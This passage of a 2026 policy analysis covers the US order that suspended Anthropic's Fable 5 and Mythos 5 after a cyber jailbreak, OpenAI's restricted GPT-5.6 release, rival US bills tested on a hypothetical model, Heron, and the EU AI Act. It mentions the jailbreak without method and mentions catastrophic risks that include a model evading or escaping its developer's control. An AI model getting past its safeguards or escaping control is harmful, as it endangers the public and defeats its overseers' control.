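Officials gave more than one explanation. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Amodei refused to fix it, according to Rozenshtein and to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

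The National Security Agency reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. According to a Washington Post account summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the suspected company, denied any link to China.

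This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners already had that model with its cyber safeguards lifted, so they did not need a jailbreak. If the worry was who those partners were, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

In July, BIS undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because an "is informed" letter does not require their review.

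Kessler's account is possible, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its release. But if those tests had revealed an unacceptable danger, officials should have objected before 9 June. The only new information about the model publicly known to have reached them over the next three days was Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's evaluation could have justified an emergency order, but nobody outside the government can check without seeing the evaluation.

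Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether it was based on objective security concerns. According to Kahn, an unnamed source complained to Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The remark made the order look less like a technical judgement, because a reviewer's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak works.

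### The terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense for a rule about access, because the government knew who would use it, while anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

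Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which stops Amazon's technique almost every time but gives programmers more false alarms. Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris had warned in June that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model worse for defence, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders. If weaker models can do the same work, the classifier did little to hinder attackers, who could use those models instead. It may have been most useful as a concession that let both sides end the dispute.

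Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, and to its safeguards, with help from Anthropic staff. The company will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, give them its new safeguards to test and provide computing power for government research. It will also work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard. Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentions a pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks", according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

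These promises are not legally binding, and Anthropic has not said what would happen if it broke one. But it has a strong reason to keep them, because it had just lost its best products for more than two weeks while preparing to sell shares to the public.

### GPT-5.6 and the request that was not an order

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without receiving a letter. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials approved each customer individually, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limited release and that this arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

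The strongest version, Sol, roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete exploit on its own. The request was therefore fairly consistent with an official's statement to Axios two weeks earlier that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

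CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the preview. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and called the government's technical abilities impressive.

In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source described the outcome as a green light. A White House official rejected the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official was legally correct, and OpenAI could have refused. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they do not follow the voluntary process, a threat that the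 order against Anthropic had made credible.

An informal request is less disruptive than an order, and no customer lost a model they were already using. But a request is harder to challenge. Legion LegalTech could ask a court to overturn a letter, while a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no government decision to contest.

### Allies lose access

The order treated Canada the same way as China. Anthropic already withheld its models from foreign adversaries, so outside the United States the order mostly affected friendly countries. Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

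At the G7 summit in France the following week, President Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving allies access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). An EU spokesman said any solution should not discriminate against partners, according to the Grenada Chronicle. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said he wanted partner countries to help set common standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

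The order also undercut American trade policy. The administration wants allies to buy a full set of American AI products, from chips to models, and Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* points out that allies are hard to persuade while the US refuses foreigners its most advanced models. A bank in Toronto that had built its software checks around Fable 5 lost them in an evening, and would now have a reason to keep a second supplier, perhaps a Chinese one that Washington cannot cut off.

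On 1 July people everywhere could use Fable 5 again, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations and was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

### The order as regulation

The order bound a company that had refused a request, which a voluntary framework cannot do. It also worked in less than five hours, which is too fast for ordinary rulemaking. If the jailbreak really had given the public Mythos 5's hacking skills, that speed would have been valuable, because nobody can take back an exploit once an attacker has it.

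Even with better testing before release, regulators would still need the power to act afterward. The government and several outside groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within days. A regulator that could act only before release would have no response to the next jailbreak.

The order lacked a standard that anyone could read in advance. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that the government might have used. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the second, it would restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, however common the ability is. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard. The second is easier to apply and allows earlier action, but could cover nearly every frontier model. Officials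 never said which they were using. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, because all frontier models have such jailbreaks.

The government also treated similar models differently. GPT-5.5 found the same flaws and stayed on sale without restrictions. The official who spoke to Axios said that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos. That distinction is reasonable because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, but the government had not published the bar, so developers and customers could not tell which models were above it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list the technical features that concern it in a temporary export category, which would at least apply to every developer.

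Anthropic also had no clear way to get the decision reversed. It could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but it had no published criteria to meet, and the government had no deadline to answer. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what would lead him to lift the requirement, who would decide and when. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem first, according to the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. Anthropic eventually got its models back online by negotiating with the officials who had imposed the requirement.

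Many critics of the order still want the government to have the power to block a model. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said it must be able to do so in extraordinary situations, but through a consistent process protected from "impulse and political favoritism", according to MeriTalk. In October Anthropic proposed requiring the government to seek a court order to block a model that a review finds seriously dangerous, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, so this may not take much longer than a letter from Lutnick. But a judge would need a legal definition of "seriously dangerous", which export law does not contain.

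## Bills in Congress: who could stop a release, and on what evidence

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, no statute defined what he had to prove, how soon he had to answer the company, or when the order had to end. Three texts from the second half of 2026 would settle these questions differently.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit models to the NSA before release. Anthropic's own draft, which it circulated in Congress in October, would leave the decision to a judge. None of the three proposals is law.

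The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Trahan cited Mythos's hacking skills as a reason for joining. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two then split the draft into smaller bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight House committees.

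### Which companies and which dangers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Heron, at 2 × 10^26, qualifies. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
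| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass. The verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. If Heron's developer had earned only $3 billion in three years, nobody outside the company would have to make that judgement. The Secretary could still suspend Heron, but would be less likely to learn of a reason to.

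The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model evading control. Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds but covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

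Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. All three texts cover Heron's skill in virology.

### Heron, due for release on 1 March

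Suppose Heron's developer is very large, the necessary agencies and verifiers are already operating, and the company plans a general release on 1 March. On 10 February, evaluators find that Heron gives novices serious help towards a biological weapon and that the planned classifier doesn't reliably block that help.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
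| Who evaluates Heron | A verifier licensed by Commerce and hired by the developer | The NSA | An evaluator registered with Commerce, whom the developer may pay |
| When the government learns of an imminent danger | Within 72 hours of the verifier's conclusion | At once, because the NSA runs the tests | Within 72 hours of the end of the assessment |
| Who can stop the release | The Commerce Secretary | The NSA, by recommending changes | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
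| If the government is late | Heron goes on sale, but the Secretary can still suspend it | Heron may go on sale | Heron goes on sale, but a judge can still suspend it |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier has until 13 February to refer Heron to the Secretary. The Secretary has no deadline for responding, but the company can release the model if the Secretary hasn't acted by 1 March. The Secretary can act by issuing a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary can issue the order without waiting, but must explain why in writing.

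Say the company receives a provisional order on 20 February. These are the latest dates for what follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company asks for a hearing |
| 1 April | The Secretary decides the case |
| 6 April | The provisional order expires, unless a final order replaces it |
| 5 July | A final order issued on 6 April expires, unless the Secretary renews it |

The order could therefore keep Heron off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company can also apply to have the order lifted and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

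The Secretary can ban Heron outright or issue an order that applies only to particular users, uses or ways of getting access, so vaccine laboratories might get the model while the public waits for a better classifier. An order can also cover development and use inside the company, which would turn an access rule into a pause for that developer. By default it extends to fine-tuned versions of Heron and to later models trained largely on Heron's outputs, so the company could not avoid it by selling a close copy under another name.

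The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. That would seriously deter a company that had only just reached the very large tier, which would earn about $4.6 million a day. It would matter much less to a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. Executives there would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, which is up to ten years in prison.

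The public might hear about the problem late. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, but the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it received the report on 10 February, it could wait until 12 March, though it would have to publish the results of its own risk assessments, with redactions, by 1 March.

Under the American AI Security Act, the company would have to plan further ahead. The NSA has 30 days to examine a model and can extend the review once by another 30, so the company would need to give it access by 30 January to have any chance of launching on 1 March. If the NSA recommended, for example, a stronger classifier and identity checks for virology users, the company would generally have to make those changes before releasing Heron.

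If the NSA had found the danger by 1 March but not finished its review, it could continue the review until 31 March. After that, according to MeriTalk, the company could release Heron because the government had missed its deadline. The deadline prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could fail to stop a dangerous model in time.

Anthropic's draft starts the 72-hour reporting period when the assessment is complete, which is later than under the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator who saw the danger on 10 February but completed the assessment on 5 March would have until 8 March to report it, a week after Heron's release. If the assessment ended on 10 February, Commerce would know by 13 February and could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend Heron. The court could probably rule before the 1 March release if the government had enough evidence.

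### How close the danger has to be

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require an "imminent" risk. Heron's developer could argue that there isn't one, because on 10 February nobody outside the company can use Heron and investigators know of no one planning an attack.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm, so the definition seems to be met when that risk is near, even if an attack isn't. A general release in less than three weeks would create that risk, so the Secretary would have a good case for stopping it. A judge applying Anthropic's draft might read "imminent" the same way, but a judge who required evidence of a particular plot would almost never stop a release in advance.

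The proposals also differ in how strong the evidence must be. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without first preparing a technical assessment. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Courts can review a provisional order by itself only on constitutional grounds, and can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a release.

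Imagine that only 20 novices took part in the test of Heron, and those who used it did better by a margin that might be due to chance. This result could justify a provisional order while evaluators ran a larger test, but a judge might refuse to suspend a product on such thin evidence. Acting on the weaker evidence is reasonable if a mistaken suspension costs a company six weeks of sales and a mistaken release could lead to an epidemic. It is much less reasonable if officials often suspend products wrongly, or do so deliberately.

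The FRONTIER Act also limits a defence that Anthropic used in June, when it showed that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. Heron's developer could cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot with equally bad safeguards. This would prevent developers from using each other's releases to justify their own. It would also let the Secretary suspend one of several equally dangerous models and leave the rest on sale.

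The bill also gives the verifier and the Secretary different tests, which could lead them to different conclusions. The verifier asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must refer the model to the Secretary only if the model fails that test and the danger is imminent. The Secretary's test doesn't mention benefits. If Heron were expected to bring great progress on vaccines, the verifier might pass it even though the Secretary would have grounds to suspend it. The Secretary can act without a referral, but might not know there was a reason to.

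### Tests that cannot stop a release

Two other proposals would require testing but give the tester less power. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Under their bill, a developer could not deploy an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. In the bill as introduced, the programme's stated purpose is to give Congress data on which to base regulation. A bad result for Heron would therefore serve more as an argument for a later law than as a veto on its release.

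The Energy Department is well suited to run such tests because its national laboratories already work on nuclear and biological threats. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by MIRI, which drafted the treaty to halt AI development, welcomes the bill because it would create a domestic institution and give the government a better view of the technology. A country would need both to enforce limits on training later.

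OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make tests for severe risks mandatory, but its evaluators could not block a release. Its other requirements include audits, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet, and that the blueprint doesn't set out the order in which to develop those methods.

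That criticism applies to the stronger bills too. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids it by having each would-be verifier propose its own methods, which the Commerce Department then accepts or rejects. This lets several approaches compete. But two verifiers might reach different conclusions about Heron, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

### What Anthropic asked for in June and in October

In June, Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer enough, and its Advanced AI Framework called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments. The framework would also require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain security programmes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

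The October draft keeps most of these duties and adds protection for whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But it narrows the power to block a model. The June framework listed a ban on further releases as a penalty for a developer that hadn't fixed a fault, and a regulator could impose it without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the draft, only a judge can stop a model, and only if the risk is imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals, which is true of the duties but overstates how closely the blocking power matches.

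An earlier sign of the change may have come in July. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to agreeing on a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which summarises a Punchbowl report. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions and wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks.

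Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its products hard to suspend. It also had good reason to distrust the Commerce Department after the June order, and a judge would have asked the government for evidence before Fable 5 went offline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft does seem weaker on the power to stop a release.

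Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Its October draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions are compatible if the bill would be a strong federal law, which its critics dispute. Anthropic later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

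### What would happen to state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to CSIS. SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model and gives developers 15 days to tell the state about most critical safety incidents, while New York allows 72 hours. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies.

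The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models, in a provision that would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not have affected most rules on what companies do with a model after deployment, such as laws on companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

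The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the override appears to cover existing laws. The bill forbids states to enforce such obligations as well as to adopt them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

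Overriding the three laws would not make Heron easier to release, because none of them lets a state block a model. For a very large developer, the federal duties would be at least as demanding as the state ones in most respects. But states could no longer go further. If Congress passed the bill and the Commerce Department then neglected it, California could not require developers to get an independent certificate before releasing a model, because the bill expressly overrides that kind of requirement.

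States could still protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, enforce general laws and decide what their own agencies buy. A state attorney general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue a developer for up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's transparency or verification rules. But only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order.

Brad Carson of ARI called the June override a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticised the June draft's limit at a debate in December,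 saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill would last longer, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

Technology companies want one set of rules. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about a bill that applies to only a few developers. Those developers could afford to write several similar reports. Contradictory rules would be a larger problem, such as two states requiring different tests for the same danger.

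On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, which lawyers call floor preemption. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. For example, a state law that required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits would be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. Courts could compare the two laws duty by duty, but companies might then have to follow parts of both.

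### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of prior review often compare AI models to medicines. They usually argue that a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a company should not be able to sell Heron until somebody approves it.

The American AI Security Act is closer to an older version of drug law. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the FDA assigned the application for thalidomide, a sedative, to Frances Kelsey, who was not satisfied with the safety data. Each time she asked for more, the 60 days restarted. By late 1961 doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's active approval before a drug could be sold, and proof from the manufacturer that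 it worked.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill also allows 60 days in total and lets the company go ahead if the government is late. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency gets only one extension, so an NSA reviewer with doubts about Heron could not use Kelsey's method. Congress could instead bar companies from selling a model until the government makes a decision. That would better protect the public when testing is slow, but officials could then block a model indefinitely by never finishing, so the bill would need to give companies a way to force a decision.

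The FDA also has much better evidence to work with. Scientists have agreed for decades on the basic design of the clinical trials its reviewers read. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, but users can find new ways to get help from Heron a month after its release. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, while Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November. At that pace, a reviewer would often approve a model after its successor was ready.

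Heron also differs from a medicine in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a medicine gets most of its benefits and side effects, and can decide whether it is worth taking. A biologist who uses Heron gets the benefits, but an epidemic would harm strangers who never agreed to the risk. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would still have to weigh those benefits against that risk. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened, so two honest verifiers' estimates for Heron could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

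A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, while patients may keep pills at home for years. Emergency suspension therefore works better for models than for medicines, as long as the developer hasn't published the weights.

Drug law has both kinds of power. In 1977 the US health secretary used an emergency provision for "imminent hazards" to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug sold since the 1950s. Prior review had missed or underestimated a danger that became clear with wider use. For AI models, prior review is the better protection against dangers that testers can find in a few weeks, because it can stop a release before the public gets access. Emergency suspension is needed for dangers that testers can't find in that time, including new jailbreaks. A jailbreak discovered a week after Heron's launch would not by itself start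 another NSA review, because it isn't a substantial modification of the model.

Congress could pass both bills, but it would have to reconcile them. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Another law could create an exception only by expressly citing that section of the act. Without that citation, Heron's developer could argue that the NSA had no power to delay the model's release because of such a risk.

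### Misuse, capture and missing expertise

A president who wanted to punish a company could use any power to stop releases against it. Anthropic's disputes with the government make this a practical concern. The Pentagon applied its supply-chain label to Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*.

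The FRONTIER Act constrains the Secretary through procedure. The Secretary must give reasons, tell Congress about an order within three days, publish final orders and state what the company has to do to get an order lifted. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These rules would make it harder to carelessly issue an order like the one in June. But the Secretary works for the president, can appoint the officer who runs the hearing, and could keep Heron off the market for 45 days before a court looked at the evidence. That delay would be a considerable penalty for the company, because the model may be out of date within months.

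The rule barring other officials from restricting models also has a gap, because it applies only when they act on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. A future Commerce Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the rule doesn't apply. Anthropic's draft gives better protection against abusive orders issued under it, since a judge would have to agree first, but a court-only rule could also lead a hostile government to look for other laws to use.

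Another objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic wrote one of the texts, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would depend for their income on the companies they judge. Only a few developers spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so a verifier might have two or three customers and could hardly afford to lose one.

The bill requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to disclose its sources of funding. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has passed turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the fault and the developer failed to act on its advice. This gives it a strong reason to report problems. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main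 penalty for carelessness. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register and forbids payments that depend on the result, which is a weaker check than a licence.

The most expensive duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to the largest developers, and a start-up that trains smaller models has none of these. This makes the common complaint that such laws protect large firms from new rivals less convincing here. The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper, but it cannot lower them if smaller models become dangerous.

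The lack of expertise may be the hardest problem to fix by changing a bill's wording. Gottheimer argues that private testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has both for hacking, but Heron's danger is biological, so the agency would need help from biologists elsewhere in the government to judge it in 30 days. A trial with novices would be especially hard to run in that time because testers have to recruit participants, give them enough time to learn, and keep the results secret.

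The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed verifiers, but no organisation has a licence yet. A new under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the first assessment might not arrive until the second half of 2028. The emergency power would take effect immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could suspend models with no licensed verifier to provide the evidence.

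### After the November elections

The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of both houses, and therefore many more Republican votes.

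The FRONTIER Act is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package. If the House and Senate don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

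Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would protect stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan hasn't released the full text. The changes should win over some Democrats who disliked the override of state laws. But the override was Obernolte's original reason for seeking a bipartisan bill, and without it the four Republican votes in the Senate may be harder to find.

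The American AI Security Act is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees and will lapse on the same day, as will the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Gottheimer has said the new Congress could act early on national security and critical infrastructure. Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft, and OpenAI's blueprint is a policy paper that a member of Congress would first have to turn into a bill.

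All of them will compete with proposals that go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain kinds of catastrophe. Under Lieu's plan, the government would not need to predict whether Heron would cause a disaster, but it could order a shutdown only after one had happened.

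## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that covers frontier models. Developers can release a model without a licence, but they must first assess and reduce its risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then demand changes or take the model off the market. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, does most of this work.

The Act began as a law on AI products built for a particular purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

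### Which models, and what their developers owe

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Heron's training took 20 times as much. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the guidance for such models, and expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it and to consider capabilities as well as training compute.

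The European Commission says a developer of a covered model must notify it, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

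The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. One of its three chapters covers safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta has not signed. It must still obey the Act, and the Commission has told companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

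### The safety chapter, step by step

Suppose Heron's developer has signed the Code and plans to release the model in Europe on 1 March. By 15 February it must have an approved framework, a document that sets out how it manages risk. It then has to complete these steps:

| Step | What the developer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Considers four listed risks and looks for others | The developer, taking account of any warnings from the AI Office |
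| Analyse them | Runs tests and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is | The developer, with evidence from outside evaluators |
| Set criteria | Defines in its framework how much risk is acceptable | The developer |
| Decide whether to proceed | Compares Heron's risks with those criteria | The developer |
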